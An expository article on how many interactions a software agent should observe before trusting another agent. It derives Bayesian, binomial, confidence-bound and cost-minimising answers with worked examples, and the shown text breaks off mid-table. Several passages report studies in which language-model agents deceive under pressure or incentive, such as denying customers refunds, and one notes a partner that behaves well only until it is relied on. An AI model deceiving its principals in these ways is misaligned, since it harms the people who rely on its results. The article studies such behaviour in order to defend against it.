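# How many interactions an agent needs before trusting another agent

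## The decision and the ways it goes wrong

In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues a goal with some independence on behalf of a person or an organisation. Agents often rely on one another's work, which is risky because the other agent may be careless or dishonest. For example, an agent may have to deliver a market report by the evening and need a second agent, with which it has never dealt, to collect sales figures for two hundred shops. Checking every figure would take as long as collecting them, but the first agent can begin with small jobs. Each time, it asks for one shop's figures and checks them against that shop's published accounts. After enough matches, it hands over the rest. It may end up trusting a dishonest helper if it sets too few small jobs, and the report will be late if it sets too many.

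The *truster* is the agent deciding whether to rely on another agent, the *partner*. An *interaction* is one occasion when the truster sees whether the partner behaved well or badly; here, each small job is one. A *deceiver* is a partner that deliberately gives false or harmful results in some or all of its interactions, though one that did so in all of them would fail the first check. The *deception rate*, d, is the fraction of a deceiver's interactions in which it deceives. The *share of deceivers*, π, is the fraction of possible partners that are deceivers, before the truster has observed anything.

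Honest partners also give wrong results. The *honest error rate*, e, is the fraction of an honest partner's interactions that go wrong by accident. An accident and a lie can look the same, and telling them apart takes some effort even in a laboratory. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers had language models play customer-service agents with a private business reason to deny customers a refund or some other entitlement. Before each conversation, they asked the same model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the company owed the customer, and they scored only the cases in which it did. A truster can seldom run such a test, so when it sees a wrong result, it has to infer from the record what sort of partner produced it.

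### Three costs

*False trust* means relying on a deceiver. The *loss from false trust*, L, is the total expected damage from doing so. In the example, it covers the wrong figures and whatever the report's readers lose by acting on them. *False distrust* means rejecting an honest partner. The truster then does the work itself or starts again with another stranger. This mistake is easy to overlook because the truster never learns what the rejected partner would have done. The truster also loses something by delaying the decision. The *cost per interaction*, c, is the time, money or work it loses on one more interaction before deciding, whether the partner is honest or not.

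*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) tested this choice in puzzle games where language-model agents could pay a coin to check a partner's answer or skip the check and risk a fatal wrong answer. The agents checked a partner with a record of correct answers far less often than a partner with no record, but a single early failure by the partner largely prevented this reduction in checking.

More interactions usually make both mistakes rarer, because they give a deceiver more chances to reveal itself and let an honest partner build a record that a deceiver could not easily match. But a truster that rejects its partner at the first bad result will reject more honest partners the longer it watches. If an honest partner errs 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of at least one error in ten interactions. Longer observation therefore reduces false distrust only if the truster weighs the whole record. Each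 interaction also delays the decision further.

The truster can fix the number of interactions in advance, or it can follow a *stopping rule*, which tells it after each interaction whether to trust, reject or keep observing. After deciding to trust a partner, it can still check that partner occasionally, which is called a *spot check*. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models players who check less once a partner has cooperated for a while. When checking lowers their payoff enough to matter, these players can do better than players who check every move.

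### A running example

Suppose that one possible partner in five is a deceiver (π = 0.2), that a deceiver deceives in half of its interactions (d = 0.5), and that honest partners make no mistakes (e = 0). The agent loses one unit for each interaction (c = 1) and 100 units if it relies on a deceiver (L = 100). These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not measurements.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a partner is a deceiver after a run of clean interactions. It is easiest to follow with a crowd. Out of 1,000 possible partners, 200 are deceivers and 800 are honest. In the first interaction half of the deceivers deceive, which leaves 100 deceivers with a clean record beside all 800 honest partners. A partner that has passed one interaction is therefore a deceiver with a chance of 100 in 900, or about 11%.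 Each further interaction halves the deceivers again and leaves the honest partners untouched:

| Clean interactions | Deceivers left | Honest partners left | Chance that the partner is a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 800 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 25 | 800 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 800 | 1.5% |

For n clean interactions, and with no honest errors, the general formula is

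P(deceiver | n clean) = π(1 − d)ⁿ / [π(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − π)].

A single bad interaction is enough for the agent to decide against trusting its partner. Honest partners never err in this example, so the partner must be a deceiver.

A deceiver has a 1 in 16 chance, about 6%, of getting through four interactions undetected. This is easy to confuse with the chance that a partner that has got through four is a deceiver, which is only 1.5% because most of the partners that get through were honest to begin with. The truster needs the chance that its partner is a deceiver, because multiplying it by L gives the expected damage from trusting. That damage is 20 units for a complete stranger and about 1.5 after four clean interactions, and the truster can weigh the reduction against the four units that the interactions cost.

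### Three meanings of "the rate of deception"

In the literature, "rate of deception" and similar terms refer to three different quantities: the share of deceivers, π; the deception rate proper, d; and the share of liars among the agents a truster asks about a partner. An answer for one of these can be badly wrong for another.

The most likely mistake is to confuse π with d, because the overall rate of deception is their product. In the running example, 10% of all interactions with strangers are deceptive (0.2 × 0.5), but a truster that knows only this rate cannot tell how long to watch. The rate would also be 10% if one partner in ten always deceived and the rest never did, and then a single clean interaction would prove a partner honest. It would be 10% again if every partner deceived a tenth of the time, and then no amount of observation would find an honest one.

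In the formula, the share of deceivers determines how suspicious the truster is at the start, and the deception rate determines how much it learns from each clean interaction. The next table shows how many clean interactions it takes to lower the chance that the other agent is a deceiver to about 1.5%, the level reached after four in the running example.

| Share of deceivers (π) | Deception rate (d) | Clean interactions needed |
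|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 27 |

An agent needs four more interactions if deceivers are ten times as common, but twenty-three more if each deceiver deceives one-fifth as often. Deceivers that seldom deceive therefore take more interactions to detect, although they may also do less damage once trusted, which would lower L.

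Differences in d of this size do occur. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven language models a sequence of fourteen linked consulting tasks under a supervising agent, with unexpected events to put them under pressure. A separate auditing model then read the full history and marked each interaction as deceptive or not. The deceptive fraction ranged from 0.214 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.793 for DeepSeek V3-0324. With π at 0.2, a truster would need twelve clean interactions to reach 1.5% if deceivers acted at the lower rate, and two if they acted at the higher rate. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the pressure was deliberate, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model deceives in ordinary work, but they do show that no single value of d fits all partners.

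The share of liars among advisers affects how many agents a truster should ask, but not how many direct interactions it needs if it relies only on its own observation. In *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, Sen and Sajja (2002) studied agents that choose a service provider by majority vote among other users, when a known number of those users always report the opposite of what they believe. They gave a formula for the smallest number of users to ask so that truthful ones form a majority with a chosen probability. For a 95% chance of a truthful majority in a group of 40, a truster must ask 5 users if there are 8 liars and 11 users if there are 12.

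### What the example assumes

The example holds the deception rate fixed, a common starting point in the field. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), each agent has a fixed type, and rewards or sanctions do not affect its trustworthiness. Language models do not fit this assumption well. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral versions of workplace tasks with versions that add pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict. Across nine models, the additions raised deception even where it had been rare. Xu and colleagues also found more deception as pressure rose from low to high, though one of the two models they examined, GPT-4o, deceived less at the most extreme level. A truster that watches a partner do small, easy jobs may therefore measure a lower d than the partner will have on the large job, and in the worst case the partner behaves well only until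 the truster relies on it.

The calculation also treats interactions as independent, so each clean result counts in full, but four correct figures from the same shop's accounts are weaker evidence than four from different shops. Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt (2002) made the same assumption in *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* and called it unrealistic for two agents that meet repeatedly.

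The next assumption is that the truster can immediately tell a good result from a bad one. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) lists two simplifying assumptions of trust research: that the outcome is known immediately and that it is either a success or a failure. If the truster notices only half of the deceptions, a deception rate of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.25, and the truster needs ten clean interactions instead of four. Some deception can be detected only later. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the auditor found 7.1% more deceptive instances when it reviewed the whole history than when it judged only the step after each event.

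One bad result is conclusive only because honest partners never fail by accident. If they failed 5% of the time and everything else stayed the same, a partner whose first result was bad would have about a 71% chance of being a deceiver, and a truster that rejected it immediately would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Finally, the truster in this example has only one partner to judge. If it had several candidates, testing one would leave less time for the others, and it would lose less by rejecting a doubtful partner if a better one were available.

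### How trust became a number

Early research on groups of agents assumed that the agents were trustworthy. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, called that assumption unreasonable and proposed that agents calculate trust instead. Marsh represented trust as a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1, which would be blind trust, on the grounds that blind trust involves no consideration of the other party and so is not trust.

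The thesis distinguishes an agent's general readiness to trust, its trust in a particular partner, and its trust in that partner for a particular job. Trust for a job is the job's usefulness times its importance times an estimate of trust in the partner, based on past dealings. An optimistic agent uses the highest of its past trust values as the estimate, a pessimistic agent the lowest, and a realistic agent the average. The agent cooperates if its trust for the job exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the job's importance times the perceived risk, divided by the sum of the partner's perceived competence and the agent's trust in the partner. Suppose usefulness is 0.8, importance 0.5, trust in the partner 0.6, risk 0.2 and competence 0.5. Trust for the job is then 0.24 and the threshold is about 0.09, so the agent cooperates.

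Marsh saw that importance can also be a reason to trust, since an urgent job has to get done and may justify taking a chance on someone. This is an early form of the trade-off between false trust and delay. For such cases Marsh proposed a second threshold, which divides by importance instead of multiplying by it. This threshold falls as importance rises, as it should, but it is never lower than the first because importance never exceeds 1. In the example it comes to 0.36 and the agent refuses. Marsh acknowledged the paradox. A more serious problem for the present question is that the formula takes no account of how much evidence lies behind the estimate, since an average of four past values can equal an average of forty.

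Mui and colleagues filled this gap by tying trust to a count of encounters. They objected that Marsh's scale was arbitrary and had problems at zero and at its extremes. They defined trust as "a subjective expectation an agent has about another's future behavior", adapting Diego Gambetta's description of trust as a subjective probability. They preferred "expectation" to stress that trust sums up the two agents' past encounters. They assumed that every possible rate of cooperation is equally likely for a complete stranger. After p good encounters out of n, the expected chance that the next one will be good is (p + 1)/(n + 2).

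In the model of Mui and colleagues, four good encounters out of four give a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that the next will be good. In the running example, the same record gives a chance above 99%. The difference comes entirely from what the truster knows beforehand. In the running example, it knows that four partners in five never deceive and that the rest deceive half the time. Mui and colleagues assume that the truster knows nothing about the population, so it would need 98 good encounters in a row to reach 99%. Reliable figures for π and d can therefore greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. If the figures are wrong, the truster will be overconfident after four clean interactions and unable to detect the error from those results alone.

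## How many interactions a chosen error level requires

A truster that does not know the share of deceivers, π, cannot calculate the chance that its partner is one. It can still limit the chance that a deceiver goes undetected, because that depends only on the deception rate, d, and the number of interactions, n. The truster picks an error level it will accept, such as 5%, and calculates how many interactions it needs to reach that level.

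### When honest partners never err

If honest partners make no mistakes, the truster can reject a partner at the first bad result. A deceiver behaves well in any one interaction with probability 1 − d. If its choices are independent of one another, it behaves well in all n with probability

P(deceiver passes) = (1 − d)ⁿ.

To keep this at or below a chosen level β, the truster needs (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ β. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − d), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

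n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − d).

For β = 0.05 and d = 0.5 the right-hand side is 4.3, so the truster needs five interactions.

| Deception rate (d) | Interactions for a 5% pass rate | Approximation 3/d | Interactions for a 1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 300 | 459 |

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when d is small, ln(1 − d) is about −d. It never underestimates the number of interactions needed. Statisticians call the reverse calculation the rule of three. After n clean trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Thirty clean interactions therefore make a deception rate above 10% unlikely, but they are poor evidence against rarer deception. A partner that deceives in 1% of interactions has a 74% chance of completing thirty without deceiving.

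Lowering the error level from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more interactions, whereas a tenfold drop in the deception rate requires about ten times as many.

### When honest partners make mistakes

Now suppose that honest partners produce bad results in a tenth of their interactions (e = 0.1). An honest partner has a 0.9⁵ chance, or 59%, of producing five good results in a row, so a truster that requires five rejects 41% of honest partners. If it requires 29, it rejects 95% of them. The truster has to tolerate some bad results, so its test needs two numbers: n, the interactions it will observe, and k, the number of bad results at which it rejects the partner.

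The binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly j bad results in n interactions:

P(j bad) = C(n, j) rʲ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where r is the partner's rate of bad results and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j interactions out of n. For an honest partner r = e, and adding up the terms from k to n gives the chance that the truster wrongly rejects it. For a deceiver r = d, and adding up the terms from 0 to k − 1 gives the chance that it passes.

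To find the shortest test that keeps both errors below 5%, the truster can start with a small n, take the lowest k that protects honest partners, see how many deceivers pass, and raise n until few enough do. For d = 0.5, some of the steps look like this:

| Interactions (n) | Reject at (k) | Honest partners rejected | Deceivers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 bad | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 3 bad | 3.8% | 14.5% |
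| 10 | 4 bad | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| 12 | 4 bad | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 13 | 4 bad | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The shortest test that meets both targets has 13 interactions and rejects an agent with four or more bad results. If a deceiver's good and bad results are equally likely, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely sequences of 13 results. One of them has no bad results, 13 have one, 78 have two and 286 have three, so the deceiver passes in 378 sequences, or 4.6%. Adding interactions does not always reduce both error rates, because k must be a whole number. At ten interactions, for example, the truster has to allow three bad results instead of two, and more deceivers pass than at eight.

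Accidental errors raise the requirement from 5 interactions to 13. Here d is the deceiver's total rate of bad results. If deceivers also made accidental errors in a tenth of their other interactions, that rate would be 0.55 and only 2% of them would pass.

For other values of d and e, a normal approximation saves the search. In n interactions an honest partner has ne bad results on average, with a standard deviation of √(ne(1 − e)), and a deceiver has nd, with a standard deviation of √(nd(1 − d)). Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and another 5% lies that far below. The threshold therefore has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average and 1.645 below the deceiver's. Both are possible when

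n ≈ 2.7 × [√(e(1 − e)) + √(d(1 − d))]² / (d − e)².

For e = 0.1 and d = 0.5 this gives 11, slightly less than the exact 13. It gives about 39 when d is 0.3, 133 when d is 0.2 and 467 when d is 0.15. When d equals e, no number of interactions is enough for a truster that only counts bad results, because a deceiver that lies only as often as honest partners make mistakes has the same record as they do.

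### How trust models decide that they have enough evidence

The 13-interaction test assumes that only two types of partner exist and that the truster knows how each behaves. Most trust models assume less, treating the partner's rate of good results as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Three ways to decide when the record is long enough to rely on are a bound on the error of an average, a confidence requirement on a Beta distribution, and a cautious lower estimate known as the Wilson bound.

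The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound limits the chance that an observed average lies far from the true one. Mui and colleagues used it to set a minimum number of encounters, m. The truster chooses a margin of error, ε, and a probability, δ, with which it will accept a larger error. It then needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

When Mui and colleagues combined evidence from several agents, they still counted records of fewer than m encounters but weighted them in proportion to their length, so a record with a tenth of the required encounters got a tenth of the full weight. Their model does not determine ε or δ, so somebody has to choose them.

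For an agent that wants to be 95% certain that its estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, this formula gives a minimum of 738 interactions. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives 277 because it miscalculates δ as 1 − 0.95 = 0.5 instead of 0.05. At 277 interactions, the bound guarantees the desired accuracy with a probability of only about one half.

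The bound is also very cautious because it has to hold whatever the partner's true rate is. By the normal approximation, a truster needs about 385 interactions for this accuracy if the partner behaves well half the time, and about 73 if it behaves well 95% of the time. So 277 would be enough for a partner that behaves well more than about three-quarters of the time. But the truster does not know beforehand whether its partner is this reliable, and the formula cannot use the results as they come in.

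A criterion based on the Beta distribution does make use of them. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, presented a trust model called TRAVOS, in which the truster begins, as in the model of Mui and colleagues, by considering every rate of good behaviour equally likely. After g good and b bad results, a Beta distribution with parameters α = g + 1 and β = b + 1 describes what it believes about the rate. (This β is unrelated to the error level above.) The distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 that becomes narrower as evidence accumulates. The trust value, τ, is its mean, α/(α + β). The confidence, γ, is the share of the area under the curve that lies within ε of that mean:

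γ = ∫ xᵅ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹ dx from τ − ε to τ + ε, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1.

If γ is below a minimum level, the truster looks for more evidence, which in TRAVOS means asking other agents. In the version of TRAVOS described in *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020), the user sets this minimum. In an example with ε = 0.1, four good results and three bad ones (parameters of 5 and 4) give a confidence of about 0.4, while parameters of 19 and 20 give 0.8.

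For a clean record the integral has a simple solution. The area under the curve to the left of x is xⁿ⁺¹, so once the mean is within ε of 1,

γ = 1 − [(n + 1)/(n + 2) − ε]ⁿ⁺¹.

A truster that wants 95% confidence needs 18 interactions at ε = 0.1, or 38 at ε = 0.05, if every result is good. If results are mixed, at ε = 0.05 it needs about 140 interactions with a partner that gives 90% good results and about 380 with one that gives 50%. An unexpected result can also lower the confidence, γ. If a partner gives 18 good results and then a bad one, γ at ε = 0.1 falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the truster has to resume observing.

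Eighteen bad results in a row produce the same confidence, γ, as eighteen good ones, because the truster is then equally sure that the partner is unreliable. A truster using this criterion therefore also needs a separate minimum for τ and a record of the right kind of work. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), the journal version of the paper, assumes that all the interactions in a record involve similar obligations and recommends assessing a partner separately for different ones. An agent that has watched its partner look up sales figures would have to start counting again before trusting it with payments.

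Wang and Singh, in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, measured confidence without a margin of error. They started from the same kind of curve, f(x), and calculated how far it departs from the flat line that represents complete ignorance:

certainty = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx from 0 to 1.

Certainty is 0 before any interactions and approaches 1 as they accumulate, but it also depends on whether the results agree. Four interactions give a certainty of 0.54 if all four went the same way and 0.29 if they split evenly. An earlier measure by Audun Jøsang and colleagues gives 0.80 in both cases because it counts only the number of interactions. A truster using it would stop after the same number of interactions however mixed the results were. When the proportion of good results stays about the same, certainty grows slowly, from 0.46 after 6 good results out of 8 to 0.70 after 69 out of 98. By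 Wang and Singh's formula, a partner with only good results needs 46 interactions to reach 0.9. As *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* points out, such a measure lets a truster screen out partners it knows too little about, even if their success rate looks high.

The Wilson lower bound combines the estimate and the confidence in a single number. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used it in a design for language-model agents that keep a common store of facts. When two agents write contradictory facts, a program scores each claim by its age, the evidence for it and the past reliability of the agent that made it. For high-stakes decisions, the design replaces the agent's plain success rate with a lower estimate:

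W = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of correct results among n, and z = 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval. For a clean record p = 1. The square root then equals z/2n, the two terms in z²/2n cancel, and the formula reduces to

W = n / (n + 3.84).

Four clean results give 0.51 and ten give 0.72, although the expected success rate after four is 0.83 in the model of Mui and colleagues. Jlassi and colleagues did not set a level that an agent must reach. If a truster required 0.9, its partner would need 35 clean interactions. One bad result would raise that number to 53, and two to 69.

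A requirement of 0.9 can shut out honest partners. With e = 0.1, an honest partner's success rate settles at 0.9, and the lower bound approaches 0.9 from below without reaching it. The partner can then qualify only through a lucky run, such as succeeding in all of its first 35 interactions, which has a 2.5% chance. With e = 0.05, it would need about 139 interactions at its usual success rate. The truster therefore has to set the requirement well below the success rate it expects of an honest partner. If e is 0.1 and the requirement is 0.7, about 21 interactions are enough.

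In this design, an agent without a history starts at 0.5, and its score drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after a month without activity. Each subject has a separate score, so an agent with a long record in coding still starts from 0.5 in medicine. Jlassi and colleagues tested how well their program settles contradictory claims, so their experiments don't support any particular threshold for how many interactions a truster should demand.

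### Why a precise estimate takes longer than a choice between two types

The requirements range from 5 interactions to 738, mostly because the criteria answer different questions.

| What the truster wants to know | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| Is this a deceiver with d = 0.5, if honest partners never err? | 5 |
| Is this an honest partner with e = 0.1 or a deceiver with d = 0.5? | 13 |
| Is the Wilson lower bound on its success rate at least 0.9? (clean record) | 35 |
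| What is its success rate, to within 0.05? (Beta, clean record) | 38 |
| What is its success rate, to within 0.05? (Beta, half the results good) | about 380 |
| What is its success rate, to within 0.05? (Chernoff–Hoeffding, any record) | 738 |

Chance variation in an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions, so a truster needs four times as many interactions to halve the margin of error. But if it only has to distinguish a partner that goes wrong 10% of the time from one that goes wrong 50% of the time, it can draw the line at 30% and will misclassify a partner only if the observed rate is off by at least 20 percentage points. Widening the margin from 5 to 20 percentage points divides the number of interactions required by the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound by sixteen, from 738 to 47.

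For each type, only an error in one direction does harm. For example, an honest partner still passes if it happens to look better than it is. The one-sided bound limits the error probability to e^(−2nε²), where e is the base of natural logarithms, not the honest error rate, and it requires 38 interactions. The remaining drop from 38 to 13 comes from using exact binomial probabilities instead of a bound that has to cover every case.

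If honest partners never err, one bad result is enough to identify a deceiver. The number of interactions needed then grows in proportion to 1/d, where d is how often the deceiver deceives. If honest partners err at rate e, the number depends on 1/(d − e)² instead. For example, catching a partner that deceives once in a hundred interactions takes 299 interactions at the 5% level if honest partners never err, and about 3,100 if they err once in two hundred.

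The saving depends on knowing how often each type of partner goes wrong. If deceivers deceive 30% of the time instead of 50%, the 13-interaction test accepts 42% of them. If honest partners go wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%, it rejects 25% of them. A precise estimate of the partner's rate would not depend on these assumptions, but it would take hundreds of interactions, and the truster would still have to decide what rate is good enough. A truster that is unsure about d can instead design the test for the lowest deception rate that would do it serious harm. For d = 0.3, the test needs about 39 interactions, and it will be more reliable at catching partners that deceive more often than that.

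### What an error target leaves out

The share of deceivers appears nowhere in these calculations, though it determines what a 5% error level means for a particular truster. The 13-interaction test is the same in every row of this table:

| Share of deceivers (π) | Deceivers among the partners that pass | Honest partners among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 12.5% |
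| 0.01 | 0.05% | 78% |

If only one partner in a hundred is a deceiver, nearly four in five of the partners the truster rejects are honest, and the 1% risk that the test lowers may already have been acceptable. If half of all partners are deceivers, a truster may well find 4.6% too high.

An error target also leaves out the cost of an interaction, c, and the loss from false trust, L. Teacy and colleagues noticed a similar problem with asking other agents about a partner, since the cost of asking may outweigh a small gain in accuracy when the truster already has plenty of experience of its own. The same applies to direct observation. In the running example, where c = 1, L = 100 and π = 0.2, trusting a complete stranger loses 20 units on average. If deceivers deceived in only a tenth of their interactions, the 5% target would require 29 interactions whatever the value of L. With L still at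 100, the truster would spend 29 units on observation to avoid an average loss of 20. With L at 10,000, the expected loss from deceivers that pass would still be about 94 units after 29 interactions, and it would be worth observing for longer.

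## Choosing the number that costs least

An agent that knows what an interaction costs, and what relying on a deceiver would cost, can add up the two costs for each possible number of interactions and choose the number with the lowest total, without setting an error target. Factory inspectors face the same choice when they decide how many items to examine from each batch. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, advised them to use fixed error levels only as a last resort, and even then to adjust the levels to the costs and the batch size.

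### The cost formula

Suppose that honest partners never err and that the truster decides in advance to watch n interactions. It pays c for each one and trusts the partner if all n are clean. A deceiver passes with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so the total expected cost is

C(n) = cn + πL(1 − d)ⁿ.

In the running example (c = 1, L = 100, π = 0.2, d = 0.5), trusting a stranger immediately loses 20 units on average. The first interaction costs 1 unit and halves that loss, saving 10. The second saves 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. A fifth would save only 0.625, less than its cost of 1. The truster should therefore watch four interactions, at a total expected cost of 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 units.

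In general, after planning n interactions, the truster should add another if πLd(1 − d)ⁿ is greater than c. To get a formula for the best number, treat n as continuous and write λ = −ln(1 − d), so that (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks at the rate λ. The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that c = πLλ(1 − d)ⁿ. Solving for n gives

n* = ln(πLλ/c) / λ.

If n* is negative, the best number of interactions is zero. Otherwise n* usually lies between two whole numbers, and the truster compares their total costs. In the running example, n* is 3.8. Three interactions cost 5.5 units in total and four cost 5.25, so four is best.

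| Deception rate (d) | n* | Best whole number | Total expected cost | Deceivers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 (a tie) | 20.00 | 100% or 95% |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 7 | 16.57 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 7 | 11.19 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 8.35 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4 | 5.25 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.20 | 1% |

At d = 0.1, the number of interactions with the lowest total expected cost is far below the 29 that a 5% error level requires. The truster accepts almost half of the deceivers, because catching more of them would cost more than the damage they do. If L were 10,000, the lowest-cost number would be 51, with a total expected cost of about 60 units.

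Software engineers use the same formula to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a rule by Goel and Okumoto that gives the best testing time as ln(ab/C_r)/b, or zero if ab is no greater than C_r. Here a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds each one, and C_r is the cost of a unit of testing time divided by the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before. Replacing a with π, b with λ and C_r with c/L gives the formula for n*.

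Because of the logarithm, the best number grows slowly with the stakes. With d = 0.5, it rises from 4 to 7 to 10 as L goes from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) proves a similar result for a broad class of decisions. When observations are cheap, the best number is roughly proportional to the logarithm of their price, and it is smaller when each one is more informative. The proof assumes that no single observation is conclusive, so it does not strictly cover the running example, where one bad result is conclusive.

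### Why the number rises and then falls

In the table, the best number of interactions is highest when deceivers deceive in 10% or 20% of their interactions. Those that deceive more often are exposed quickly, so after a few clean interactions the truster gains little from watching further. As d falls, each interaction exposes fewer deceivers, so the truster needs more interactions, but each one is also worth less. The first interaction with a complete stranger saves πLd, or 20d units in the running example. When d is below 0.05, this saving is less than the one unit the interaction costs, and the truster does best to trust the stranger and accept the risk.

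The best number of interactions rises from 0 to 7 as d increases from 0.05 to about 0.09. The truster gains little from choosing the best number at the low end of this range. At d = 0.06, for instance, three interactions are best, but they save only 0.4 units compared with trusting immediately.

To find the peak, differentiate n* with respect to λ. The derivative is [1 − ln(πLλ/c)]/λ², which is zero when πLλ/c equals e (here the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718). At that point λ = ec/(πL) and n* = 1/λ, so the maximum is

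n*max = πL / (ec).

In the running example this is 7.4, at a deception rate of about 0.13, and checking whole numbers of interactions shows that no deception rate would justify an eighth. A truster that doesn't know d can therefore still limit its testing if it knows π, L and c. This limit is less helpful when the stakes are high, since it rises to about 736 interactions for L = 10,000.

All this assumes that a deceiver does the same damage however often it deceives, which is reasonable if the danger is a single theft once the partner has access to the truster's money. The assumption is less reasonable for the sales figures of two hundred shops, because a partner that lies less often leaves fewer wrong figures. If each wrong figure adds one unit of loss, L is about 200d, which is again 100 when d = 0.5.

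| Deception rate (d) | Loss (L = 200d) | Best number | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 3 | 7.10 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 4 | 6.88 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 2 | 2.36 |

When the loss grows with d, testing is worthwhile only if d is above about 0.16, and the truster never needs more than four interactions. It expects to lose most, about 7.2 units, to agents that deceive in roughly a quarter of their interactions, because they deceive often enough to do damage but still have a fair chance of passing the test. With a fixed loss, it expects to lose most to the agents that deceive most rarely.

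### When rejecting a partner is not free

The cost formula includes no cost for rejection, but a truster that rejects its partner usually has to do the job some other way, at a cost κ. Catching a deceiver then saves only L − κ, which should replace L in the formula. Goel and Okumoto made the same adjustment for software by counting only the extra cost of a late repair.

The truster can also refuse to deal with the stranger at all and pay κ immediately. Observation is better than refusal only if

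cn + π(L − κ)(1 − d)ⁿ < (1 − π)κ.

The right-hand side is what the truster saves by using honest partners. In the running example, κ has to be above about 6.5 units for four interactions to be worthwhile. If κ is 10, the truster should observe when L is 100 but refuse when L is 1,000. So the truster should observe for longer as the possible loss grows, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it should look for another way to get the job done.

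*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reaches a matching result for an agent that can make one check before it acts on a remembered premise. Suppose the premise is false with probability p, and acting on a false premise would be so harmful that the agent would abstain without the check. A perfectly reliable check is then worth making only if it costs less than (1 − p)κ, where κ is the cost of abstaining. The size of the harm does not affect this limit because the agent would avoid the harm anyway. The check helps only by allowing the agent to act when the premise is true.

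When honest partners also fail by accident, the truster has to count the cost of false distrust. Suppose that e = 0.1, that rejecting an honest partner costs 30 units, and that L = 100 is the extra damage from relying on a deceiver instead of rejecting it. The total is then

C(n, k) = cn + πL × P(deceiver passes) + (1 − π) × 30 × P(honest partner rejected),

where k is again the number of bad results at which the truster rejects the partner. With d = 0.5, the cheapest test has five interactions and rejects a partner with two or more bad results. It lets 19% of deceivers pass and rejects 8% of honest partners, at a total cost of 10.7 units. The 13-interaction test that keeps both errors below 5% costs 14.7, because the eight additional interactions save only about four units' worth of mistakes.

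### Working to a deadline

So far each interaction has cost the same. With a deadline, an interaction costs the truster a round in which a trusted partner could have been working, and that round is worth more the surer the truster is of its partner. Suppose that the truster has T rounds. Each test uses up one and earns nothing. Afterwards an honest partner earns 1 unit per round and a deceiver costs 4 units per round, while a truster that has rejected its partner earns nothing. With π = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the expected value of each remaining round is 0.8 × 1 for an honest partner, minus 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ × 4 for a deceiver that has passed. The expected total is

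V(n) = (T − n)(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

| Tests (n) | T = 8 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 39.6 |
| 2 | **3.6** | 10.8 | 58.8 |
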